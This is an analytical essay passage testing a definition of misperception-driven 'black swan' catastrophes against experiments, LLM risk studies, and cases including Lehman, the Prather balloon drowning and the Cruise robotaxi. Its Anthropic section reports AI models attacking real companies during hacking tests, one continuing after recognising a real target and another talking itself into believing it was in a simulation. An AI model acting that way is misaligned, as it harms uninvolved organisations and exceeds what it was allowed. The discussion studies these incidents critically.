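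The rounds before the first loss don't explain this. The first loss comes in round 10 on average, and if people always took the risky option until then and half the time afterwards, they would take it in only 55% of rounds. A taste for risk doesn't explain it either, because when the payoffs were reversed, so that the risky option usually lost 1 but sometimes paid 10, people took it only 28% of the time, although it was now the better choice.

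But a small error is enough to produce this behaviour. Someone who values gains and losses equally will prefer the risky option if they give the 10% chance of loss a weight below 9.1% (one in eleven). With Tversky and Kahneman's loss function, the weight must fall below about 5.5%, which is still not close to zero. People were also less likely to repeat the risky option after losing (67%) than after winning (78%). They knew that the loss was possible but gave it too little weight.

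Experience can even override odds that people have read. In another experiment, people chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they preferred the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback they preferred the gamble.

Real disasters are usually much rarer than the losses in these experiments. A driver who samples the ford seven times has a 99.3% chance of seeing no accident, and so can overlook the risk without any psychological bias.

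### When apparent distortion is correct

In the experiments above, departures from expected value count as errors. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) shows that some of them can be optimal when a loss might cause permanent ruin. The agent in Chen's model has correct probabilities, undistorted rewards and no aversion to risk. It holds a reserve, and if the reserve falls to zero, it enters an absorbing catastrophe, a state it can never leave.

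In one example, a safe action adds 1 to the reserve. A risky action adds 24 with a probability of 65% and otherwise subtracts 30. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would always take it. The best policy takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest to catastrophe, because a loss there would also end the agent's future gains. An observer who saw only the immediate payoffs would think the agent was too afraid of losses.

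The pattern reverses when both actions reduce the reserve on average. In a second example, the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky action adds 30 with a probability of 40% and otherwise subtracts 50. The risky action loses 18 on average, but the best policy takes it in the 16 states nearest to catastrophe. In those states, the safe action leads to certain ruin on the next step, while a win from the risky action at least postpones it. Chen found the same gambling near the boundary in all 69 settings of this kind.

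Chen also calculates a coefficient that resembles loss aversion. Let $V^*(S)$ be the value of having reserve $S$, $\Delta_w$ the gain and $\Delta_\ell$ the loss, written as a negative number. The coefficient compares how much value a loss removes with how much a win adds:

$$\lambda^*(S)=\frac{|V^*(S)-V^*(S+\Delta_\ell)|}{|V^*(S+\Delta_w)-V^*(S)|}$$

In the first example it settles at about 2.23 for large reserves, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 for people. It exceeds 1 even if wins and losses are the same size. The limit is then $1/z$, where $z$ is the solution below 1 of

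$$\beta\Big[pz+\frac{1-p}{z}\Big]=1$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a win and $\beta$ is the discount factor. When $\beta$ is 0.95, the limit is 1.55 for $p$ = 55%, 2.14 for $p$ = 65% and 4.34 for $p$ = 80%.

The match with the human figure is weak evidence for Chen's argument. Far from catastrophe, both differences in the formula shrink towards zero, and only their ratio stays at 2.23. By Chen's figures, the remaining effect of the boundary falls by nearly half with every extra 30 units of reserve. The coefficient also leaves out the immediate gain or loss, which decides the choice far from catastrophe, so the agent takes the risky action with the higher expected payoff. The caution and desperation near the boundary are better evidence.

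The insurance customer may be in a similar position. If losing 1,000 would also cost them more than 500 in later income, perhaps because they could no longer afford a van, then their expected loss exceeds 15 and they should insure even if they don't distort the probability of the loss.

Chen's model does not include probability weighting, so the result offers no support for an agent that ignores rare losses. It does make such an agent harder to identify from its choices, because a firm that gambles just before bankruptcy may appear to have overlooked the danger when it had calculated the odds correctly and had no better option. Its ruin would be a catastrophe under a good-faith plan, but not a black swan, which requires a misjudgement.

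### Language models that read the odds

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, increasingly give advice and carry out plans. Researchers have tested them with the same kinds of gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of options, each presented both as gains and as losses. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on a standard series of lotteries.

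Both groups of researchers fitted Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting formula and estimated its exponent $\gamma$ from the data. A value of 1 means no distortion, a lower value means overweighting of small probabilities, and a higher value means underweighting. The last column of the table shows the weight the formula gives to a 10% chance.

| Study | Who chose | $\gamma$ | Weight of a 10% chance |
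|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ge and colleagues | People | 0.79 | 14.7% |
| Ge and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 14.2% |
| Ge and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.89 | 12.3% |
| Ge and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.81 | 14.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5-Mini | 2.89 | 0.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.65 | 0.03% |

Three of these models appear to treat a 10% chance as almost impossible, as the definition of an S-black swan requires. But the estimates provide little evidence about losses. Under the formula fitted to GPT-4.1, choices between losses are practically random, so its $\gamma$ must come from choices between gains. Wang and colleagues measured probability weighting with one set of lotteries, which had only gains, and the response to losses with a separate set. They also told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash to reason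 step by step but forbade them to calculate expected values, which is a strange restriction because the models might otherwise have done so.

The estimates also depend heavily on the method. When Ge and colleagues fitted a different version of prospect theory to the same human choices, $\gamma$ fell from 0.79 to 0.13. Two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, made almost identical choices, with a correlation of at least 0.98, but got values of 0.82 and 1.16, which imply that the first overweights small probabilities and the second underweights them. Three pairs of options are evidently too few to estimate $\gamma$ reliably. Prospect theory also failed to describe two of Wang and colleagues' seven models by their own standards for a reliable fit.

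The choices are easier to interpret. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through mathematical problems, chose much like an agent that maximises expected payoff. The correlation with such an agent was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. Conversational models also changed their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the options or described gains as losses. A model that changes its answers in this way could make a bad choice about a rare loss without having any stable view of its probability.

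*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) is the one study that estimated probability weighting separately for losses. The model Qwen had a weighting parameter of 1.00 for gains and 0.80 for losses. If the parameter works as it does in Tversky and Kahneman's formula, Qwen slightly overweighted rare losses, as people do, but less strongly. This is the most direct measurement, and it goes against the definition's assumption, but it covers only one model.

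Researchers have measured loss aversion more often. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT and Qwen decided whether to accept lotteries with a possible gain of \$6 and various possible losses. A model that accepts a possible loss of \$4 but refuses one of \$5 has a loss aversion coefficient between 6/5 and 6/4, which the researchers average to 1.35. Before the lotteries, the researchers had the models read about an experiment that had found either loss aversion or its opposite, to test whether the models would copy the finding.

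*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports loss-aversion coefficients between 0.88 and 1.59 for nine models. For people, Tversky and Kahneman estimated 2.25, and a recent meta-analysis found 1.96. Qwen's coefficient in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* was 1.54. Wang and colleagues' estimates ranged from 0.01 to 4, though the lowest values probably reflect irregular choices rather than real indifference to losses.

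Most models therefore seem to give less weight to losses, relative to gains, than people do. This makes them more likely to accept a fair bet, but it doesn't show that they overlook rare losses, because the coefficient measures how much weight a model gives a loss after accounting for its probability.

None of this evidence covers the low probabilities that matter for catastrophes. The lowest probability in Ge and colleagues' experiment was 10%, a hundred times the risk at the ford.

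### Language models that learn from results

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Conversational models changed their choices considerably, while the leading reasoning models changed theirs much less. Yet the fitted weights did not show that the leading models underweighted rare events. Their $\gamma$ was between 0.99 and 1.00 for the three leading reasoning models and between 0.72 and 0.98 for the conversational ones. For people, $\gamma$ rose from 0.79 to 0.92, so they overweighted small probabilities less than they did with stated odds but still did not underweight them.

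Learning by repeated choice is different from seeing a list of past results. Horowitz and Plonsky gave their 100-round task to agents based on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 40 agents for each combination of model and history format. The agents chose the option with the rare loss of 10 more often than people did, 74% to 90% of the time.

GPT-4o mini took the risky option 90% of the time when every prompt contained the full list of earlier results. In 98% of rounds, it chose the option that would have paid best in the previous round. An agent that followed this rule exactly would avoid the risky option for one round after each loss and then return to it. Since a loss occurs in one round in ten, it would take the risky option in about 90% of rounds. In the ford example, such an agent would take the bridge on the evening after an accident and return to the ford the next day.

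In most rounds, then, these agents behaved as if the loss were impossible, even though their input included it. People, by contrast, were most willing to take the risky option three rounds after a loss, and then gradually became more cautious, as if another loss were due.

The agents' behaviour comes close to what the definition requires, but no fixed function $w^-$ can describe it, because the same 10% loss determined their choice in the next round and had almost no influence the round after that. Both models date from 2024, and the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study did much better with written histories, so newer agents may not behave this way.

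### Agents that fit the assumption

Lee and colleagues' definition does not cover people who know the odds, because they usually overweight rare losses. It also does not cover people who have seen a loss and still give it too little weight, because the loss remains possible in their model. People who have never seen the loss give it no weight, but that is an estimation error, which the definition excludes.

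The assumption fits best where a machine or an institution systematically leaves out rare losses, such as the log that drivers fill in only when they get home, or the routing program that drops every risk below one in 1,000. If such a program also uses an instrument that cannot record losses above a certain size, it will also underestimate the size of the loss, and can meet both conditions of the definition. In these cases $w^-$ describes a known defect in a system, so there is no need to infer it from prospect theory.

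For people, the definition that requires good faith, severity and misjudgement is more useful, because it uses the model the planner actually has. If a driver has crossed the ford seven times without trouble and so believes an accident is impossible, he meets the misjudgement condition, even though he would have learned otherwise from a longer record.

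## Four recorded failures tested against the definition

To apply these definitions to a real disaster, an investigator has to ask whether the environment stayed the same, whether the planner believed the outcome was impossible, whether it misjudged how bad the outcome would be, and whether the plan was good according to the planner's own model. The planner's actions alone rarely settle the last question, so the best evidence is a record of what it believed before the failure.

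Lee and colleagues cite the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers and the drowning of a balloonist in support of their hypothesis, but they provide no records showing that either case fits it. The evidence is better for a driverless car that dragged a pedestrian and for AI models that broke into real companies' systems during tests, because software leaves logs.

### Lehman Brothers

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. According to Lee and colleagues, it failed within 72 hours "without any precursor", and only investors' opinion of it changed in that time. They add in a footnote that the bank's "loss endurance", which they say the US government put at 11.7%, stayed the same throughout.

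There were plenty of precursors. Bear Stearns, another Wall Street investment bank, had nearly collapsed in March. Lehman reported a quarterly loss of \$2.8 billion in June, and on 10 September it announced that it expected to lose another \$3.9 billion.

The claim about the last 72 hours depends on what counts as the environment. Over the final weekend, talks with possible buyers failed and the US government decided against a rescue. For Lehman's lenders, these events changed the environment because they lowered the real chance of repayment.

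The 11.7% is not evidence against this. It is presumably a capital ratio, which measures how large a loss a bank can absorb before its owners' money is gone. A bank that relies on short-term loans can run out of cash while that ratio stays the same, because lenders who refuse to renew their loans take away cash, not capital. Banks also usually report such ratios once a quarter, so an unchanged figure over three days may only mean that nobody recalculated it.

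Each investor's environment also includes the opinions of other investors. Suppose a lender to a bank can withdraw 100 today or leave it for another week. A lender who stays gets back 101 if the others stay but only 40 if they leave. Staying is worthwhile only if the chance that the others leave is below one in 61, or about 1.6%. A lender who correctly sees that chance rise from 1% to 5% should withdraw, and if enough lenders do so, the bank fails even though no one misperceived anything.

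The two parts of Lee and colleagues' account also conflict. They say the 72 hours exposed investors' earlier view of the bank as false, which implies that Lehman had been weak all along. But if 11.7% was a fair measure of its strength, investors were right to trust the bank earlier, and during the panic they overestimated the risk of default, which is the opposite of an S-black swan.

Lee and colleagues also don't show that investors thought a default was impossible. A lender who charges extra interest for the risk of default has given default a positive probability. Lee and colleagues say that investors made optimal decisions given their perception, but they don't say what any investor believed about the size of the loss, or which other plans that investor considered. The example therefore fails the question about the environment, and the other three remain open.

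### Victor Prather

On 4 May 1961, two US Navy officers, Malcolm Ross and Victor Prather, rose to 113,740 feet in a balloon launched from the aircraft carrier *Antietam*. This was an altitude record, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Stratolab*. The air sports federation FAI (2021) says the flight's main purpose was to test the pressure suits both men wore in their open gondola. Prather, a Navy medical officer, drowned and Ross survived, though Lee and colleagues describe the case as the drowning of NASA astronauts.

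The balloonists came down in the Gulf of Mexico, where a helicopter was to lift them out one at a time. Ross went first and slipped. AmericaSpace's *‘In Silent Awe’* (2013) says he fell briefly back into the water, while *PRATHER, Victor A.*, a page on the ballooning website StratoCat, says he slid partly out of the harness but recovered without falling in completely. A few minutes later, Prather lost his hold when the helicopter jerked upwards, and he fell into the sea with his visor open. Water flooded his suit. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Into the Stratosphere*, the added weight dragged him under, and he had drowned by the time a Navy diver pulled him out.

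Lee and colleagues say that Prather had opened the faceplate to breathe fresh air, and that the risk was underestimated because opening it seemed an extremely minor detail. They do not say who underestimated the risk or how they know this.

The environment was probably stationary, since Ross's slip shows that the danger already existed several minutes before Prather fell. This evidence is weak, however, because a single recovery lasting a few minutes gives little chance to see whether the probabilities stayed the same.

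Divers were present, so somebody had planned for a man in the water. If anyone overlooked something, it was probably the combination of a fall and an open visor. Suppose the chance of slipping from the line is one in 20. A planner who thinks about the fall but not the visor expects the officer only to get wet, and one who thinks about the visor but not the fall expects him only to get fresh air. Both may judge each event correctly and still leave out the one-in-20 chance of drowning. But Lee and colleagues' definition requires a planner who gives this risk no weight, and they describe these planners as having underestimated it.

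It is also unclear what it would mean for Prather to misjudge how bad the outcome was. He was a doctor and knew how bad it is to drown. If he did not realise how quickly an open suit would fill, he was wrong about what happens after a fall, which an MDP represents in its transition probabilities. An analyst who treats the whole accident as a single state, "in the water with the visor open", would instead call it an error about the reward. The same belief can therefore pass or fail the high-risk condition depending on how finely the analyst divides the states.

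Prather's fall could have followed from any of three states of mind, and only the first would meet the definition's requirement of good faith. He may never have thought of the suit flooding. He may have known the danger and trusted his grip, which would make the open visor a calculated risk. Or he may have known it and forgotten to close the visor after some nine hours in the air. Nothing in these accounts favours the first explanation over the others.

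### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) warns readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the most favourable light. Cruise and General Motors were the law firm's clients, and Cruise blacked out parts of Exponent's analysis. The visible parts still include several findings that reflect badly on the car.

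They give this sequence, in seconds before or after the car hit the pedestrian:

| Time | Event |
|---:|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet in front of the car |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders it to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
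| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again and drags her, at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels' speeds and starts to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The first of the two plans in the sequence was to drive on through the crossing. Almost five seconds before the impact, the software's predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other.

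Exponent calculates that a command to brake 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her would have prevented any contact, and the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. Koopman relies on this calculation to argue that the car could have stopped in time. Exponent nonetheless says the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. It also concludes that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her. That may be true, but it does not explain why the robotaxi's software left out a collision that its own predictions implied.

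Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They said this after the accident, when they had a reason to present it as unforeseeable, so their remarks don't prove that Cruise had thought it impossible. In Taleb's account, people make a black swan look predictable once it has happened, but Cruise's staff made the accident look unpredictable.

#### Why the car moved again

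The second plan, to pull over, is a clearer case. After a collision, the software identified which part of the car had been hit from the object's last tracked position. Just before this impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

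The software classified the collision as a side impact, so it chose a milder response than the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal impact. It tried to stop at the edge of the outermost lane, away from traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and drove forward to find a better one while the pedestrian was underneath the car.

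Exponent treats the wrong impact location as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. Correcting either would probably have kept the car still. It would have made an emergency stop if it had located the impact correctly, and a correct map would have shown that it was already at its target position.

The software had her location wrong, but failure to recognise a human being was not among the causes. When choosing its response, the software treated every object other than a vehicle or something large as a possible person, so its response accounted for a possible collision with a person.

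#### The four questions

The danger existed before that evening. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems, with production dates going back two years. The same error could follow any collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path. In the continuation of the report, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the accident, so at those rates the chance of at least one such collision was between 5% and 39%.

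Cruise made this estimate in about three weeks by reviewing old driving data and running simulations. It could therefore have checked for the problem before anyone was hurt, if it had thought to.

The software acted on a single estimate of the pedestrian's position, which in effect ruled out the possibility that she was under the car. While the car was dragging her, the software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. This fits Lee and colleagues' framework unusually well. They represent misperception as a function that replaces certain states with others in the agent's experience. Here, "pedestrian low in front" was replaced with "pedestrian at the side", and the same would have happened after any similar impact.

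A planner that considered both possibilities would have stayed where it was. Suppose blocking traffic carries a penalty of 1 and dragging a person carries a penalty of 10,000. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 10,000. The car had just hit something that it treated as a possible person and could no longer track, so no sensible estimate would have been that low. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

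The software rated the collision as less severe than it was only because it had the pedestrian in the wrong place. Its rules required an emergency stop for the collision that had really occurred, so they already treated that situation as serious. Cruise's fix was likewise to change how the software identifies collisions. The answer to the question about badness is therefore no, as far as the published rules show.

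The manoeuvre was correct under those rules for a side impact short of the lane's edge, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault. This counts as good faith if following the designers' rules is the same as choosing the best plan in the model. The rules are harder to defend. They were meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky option. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly.

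Remote operators in Arizona could have prevented the dragging, but they learned of it too late. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. A rule that made the car wait for an operator would have prevented the dragging even with the wrong impact location and the wrong map.

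Cruise's leaders then kept the fleet on the road for about three more weeks. The chief executive justified this by calling the accident an "extremely rare event". He may have been right that it was rare, but he and more than a hundred employees knew about the dragging by the next day, so another such accident in those weeks would have resulted from a calculated risk.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

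On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

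Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six affected the same organisation. The account is Anthropic's own, and the company was still discussing an outside review with the evaluator METR when it published. The account also relies on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which may not reflect everything that determined their actions.

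The connection was open from the start of each run, so the instructions were false and the environment did not change in the relevant sense. A realistic target did not prove the instructions false, as Anthropic points out, because test designers often make their simulations look real. The models therefore had good reason at first to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. They differed in what they did when better evidence appeared.

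#### Opus 4.7

In the four runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it, obtaining passwords and access to several hundred rows of company data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

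Anthropic says that models that continued after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. Its description supports this for only two of the four runs, in which Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. If Opus 4.7 sincerely concluded that the company had agreed to be attacked, continuing could have been a good plan according to its own model of the situation. For the other two runs, Anthropic reports no belief that would have made the attack acceptable.

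The record therefore does not show that Opus 4.7 as a whole acted in good faith. One could still defend it by supposing that the model gave no weight to harm to real companies. Its plan would then have been optimal whatever it believed about the target, but the false instructions would no longer explain why it continued.

#### Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained from it to get further into the company's systems.

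Early in the run, it had reasoned that the internet might be real, in which case publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." So it knew how bad the outcome would be. It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections as secure and because the computers gave the year as 2026. It never reconsidered this, even when outside systems began to install the package.

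Neither reason is good. A real computer shows the year 2026 in 2026, and a model whose training data ended earlier is likely to encounter unfamiliar names. Suppose that success in the exercise has a value of 1 and an attack on a real organisation has a value of −1,000. Publishing is then worthwhile only if the chance that the internet is real is below one in 1,001. If the model's initial estimate of that chance was 1%, lowering it below the limit would require evidence about ten times as likely in a simulation as in reality. The date is much weaker evidence than that.

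This exposes a gap in the test for good faith. The test takes the planner's model as given, so a planner that adjusts its beliefs until its plan looks acceptable will always pass. Mythos 5 ended up believing the attack was harmless, but it reached that belief on weak grounds while looking for a way to complete the task. Anthropic says that how far the model went fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings. Good faith is doubtful here, though the record doesn't rule it out.

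#### The research model

The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, searched about 9,000 targets online and broke into one company's application. For most of the run it treated real systems as simulated. It then noticed that the system it had entered belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

This is the strongest evidence of good faith in the six runs. As with the couriers, correcting a planner's model tests its good faith, and here the correction came from evidence the planners found during their tasks. The research model changed its plan in response, but Opus 4.7 did not. The comparison is rough because the two had different tasks and found different evidence, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from incidents that were not a controlled experiment. Even the research model went further before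 stopping than Anthropic would have liked.

#### The people who ran the tests

Anthropic and Irregular had also made a plan, which was to run the models without the usual safeguards against misuse to measure their full ability. That plan was reasonable if the environment was sealed, and both companies thought it was sealed. They treated an escape to the internet as so unlikely that neither checked every connection beforehand or monitored the logs as the tests ran.

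They also seem to have underestimated the possible harm. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional scenarios can appear low-risk, and that developers need to change how they think about such threats. The earliest incidents date from April, so the companies' records contained evidence of the error for months. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, and it stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. That quick change is some evidence that its earlier plan was in good faith.

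Whether stolen passwords and several hundred rows of data count as a catastrophe depends on the severity threshold. If the threshold were loss of life, none of the three incidents would qualify, whatever the planners believed.

### The answers compared

| Planner | Environment unchanged? | Outcome held impossible? | Badness misjudged? | Good plan by its own model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman's investors | No | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
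| Prather | Probably | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cruise's software | Yes | In effect | No | Yes, by its rules |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | No, it recognised the target as real | Not shown | Not supported |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | Only after dismissing the possibility | No | Doubtful |
| Research model | Yes | Until late in the run | No | Yes |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Yes | In effect | Partly | Probably |

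Misjudged badness is the condition that fails most often. The evidence goes against it for three of the seven planners and fully supports it for none. Cruise's rules called for an emergency stop after a frontal impact, Mythos 5 wrote that a real attack would be wrong, and the research model stopped once it knew that its target was real. All three were mistaken about their situation. Lee and colleagues' high-risk condition therefore excludes the Cruise dragging, although the dragging fits the rest of their definition better than either of their own examples does.

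## Whether standard risk criteria catch an outcome the model calls impossible

The courier compares her two routes by expected value alone. Research on safe reinforcement learning offers more cautious ways to compare plans, but Lee and colleagues argue that the three main ones all fail against black swans. They say worst-case planning makes the planner too cautious, risk-sensitive planning gives rare events almost no weight, and constrained planning needs limits that are hard to choose. Each complaint is partly right, but the more basic problem is that a planner has to calculate these criteria with some model. If that model contains no crash, none of the criteria can account for one.

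### Cautious criteria on two routes

A worst-case planner picks the plan whose worst result is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}V^{\pi}(w)$$

The set $\mathcal{W}$ can contain the possible random outcomes in one environment, or several models of the environment. The comparison below uses only the random outcomes.

Risk-sensitive planning often replaces the expected return with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[G]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

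Here $G$ is the total reward and $\beta$ is a negative number. The further $\beta$ is from zero, the more a large loss counts. The approximation is good only if $\beta G$ stays small.

A constrained planner maximises expected return among the plans that stay within a limit, such as a cap on the variance or on the chance of a very low return. Another risk measure, from finance, is the tail average (conditional value at risk), which is the average return over the worst 1%, or some other share, of outcomes.

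The table applies these criteria to the fast route, which gives a reward of 1 per trip and has a crash on one trip in 10,000. The slow route always gives 0.8.

| Criterion | Courier's model (no crash) | True model, crash costs 5,000 | True model, crash costs 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Worst outcome | 1 | −4,999 | −999 |
| Exponential formula, β = −0.001 | 1 | −13.6 | 0.83 |
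| Average of the worst 1% of trips | 1 | −49 | −9 |
| Chance of a return below −500 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the courier's own model, the fast route scores best on every criterion. Making her more cautious would not help, because the model predicts a single outcome, so the worst 1% of outcomes is the same as the best 1%.

Taking the tail average over the worst 1% is equivalent to letting an opponent multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 100. One crash in 10,000 then becomes one in 100, and the route is worth 1 − 50, or −49. A crash with probability zero stays at zero, so the tail average ignores it. The exponential formula ignores it too. That formula equals the lowest sum an opponent can reach by changing the probabilities, where the sum is the expected return plus a penalty for the changes, and the penalty for making an impossible outcome possible is infinite.

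A courier who knows the odds but thinks a crash doesn't reduce her return gets the same figures as in the first column, since every trip seems to return 1. Lee and colleagues suggest placing constraints on states and actions instead of returns. That would help this courier, because a limit on how often she may crash works whatever return she expects from a crash, but it wouldn't help a courier who thinks crashes are impossible.

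With the true probabilities, all four cautious criteria can reject the fast route when the crash penalty is 5,000, but the complaints about excessive caution also apply. If the penalty is 1,000, the fast route is better on average, but its tail average is −9, so the courier rejects it. She would accept it only if she averaged over at least the worst half of her trips. A cap on the chance of a return below −500 treats the two crashes alike, so it can't reject the fast route in the first case and accept it in the second. The exponential formula gets both cases right with $\beta$ at −0.001, but at −0.002 it too rejects the better route.

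Worst-case planning ignores probability, which can even make it reckless. Suppose the slow route had a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash costing 5,001. Its worst outcome would then be slightly worse than the fast route's, so a worst-case planner would choose the fast route, where crashes are 100,000 times as likely.

Lee and colleagues are only half right about variance. They say that black swans hardly affect the variance of the return because they are so rare, but variance grows with the square of the loss, and the crash, with a loss of 5,000, raises the variance from 0 to about 2,500. Their other objection, that variance misses fat tails, is better. A route that returned 50.5 or −49.5 on the toss of a coin would have the same mean and variance as the fast route but could never produce a catastrophe.

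### How large a set of models to allow for

A robust planner does not trust a single model. It starts from a nominal model, allows for every model in some set around it, and picks the policy with the highest value under the least favourable one. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) defines such a set by total variation, which limits how much probability can move:

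$$\frac12\sum_{s'}\big|\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le\rho$$

This set can include outcomes that the nominal model rules out. If the courier allows for a crash probability of up to $q$ on the fast route, the route is worth $1-5{,}000q$ in the worst model, and she rejects it once $q$ exceeds 0.00004, or one in 25,000. If the crash loss is 1,000, the threshold is 0.0002. Any allowance between the two thresholds leads to the right choice in both cases. She rejects both fast routes with an allowance of 0.001 and accepts both with an allowance of 0.00001.

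So whether robust planning is too conservative depends on the size of the set. Lee and colleagues argue that accommodating black swans requires a larger set, and they compare a planner that uses one to an investor who assumes that every bank might fail. But the investor can allow for a small chance of failure without treating it as certain. Too much caution loses the courier 0.1 a trip if the penalty for a crash is 1,000, while too little loses her 0.3 a trip if the penalty is 5,000. If she considered the two penalties equally likely, the fast route would be worth 0.7 on average and she should avoid it.

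The threshold of 0.00004 also depends on the shape of the set, because it assumes that she allows for crashes only on the fast route. If she applies the same allowance to both, each route loses $5{,}000q$ and the fast one stays ahead by 0.2, however large $q$ is. For the slow route to come out ahead, she needs a reason to trust it more, such as a longer record or a lower speed limit.

Some sets also exclude the crash at any size. A popular way to measure the difference between two models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

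$$D(\tilde P\,\|\,P)=\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s')\log\frac{\tilde P(s')}{P(s')}$$

which is infinite if $\tilde P$ gives some probability to an outcome that $P$ calls impossible. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) notes that sets based on this family of divergences stay within the outcomes of the central model. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) likewise finds that Kullback–Leibler sets leave out too many relevant distributions. A planner who uses such a set may call herself robust and still never consider a crash.

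Both papers favour the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. If the distance between two outcomes is their difference in reward, moving a probability $q$ from a safe arrival to a crash uses $5{,}000q$ of the permitted radius. If crashes are allowed only on the fast route, the courier rejects that route once the radius exceeds 0.2. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), a radius of zero leaves only the model fitted to the data, and a radius as large as the greatest distance between two scenarios gives full worst-case planning.

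The total variation penalty grows with the severity of the crash, but with this version of Wasserstein distance the penalty never exceeds the radius. A crash costing 50 million would get a smaller permitted probability, so a courier with a radius of 0.1 would still take the fast route.

The crash has to be on her list of outcomes whatever distance she uses, even with the most cautious set, which allows every distribution over the listed outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a review of the field, shows that using this set amounts to planning for the worst listed outcome.

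The courier could use her data to choose the size of the set of crash probabilities she considers. After $n$ trips without a crash, she can rule out probabilities above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After a thousand trips, the set still includes probabilities up to about 0.003, which is far more than enough to keep her on the slow route. But if couriers who crash never file a report, the set eventually excludes the true probability.

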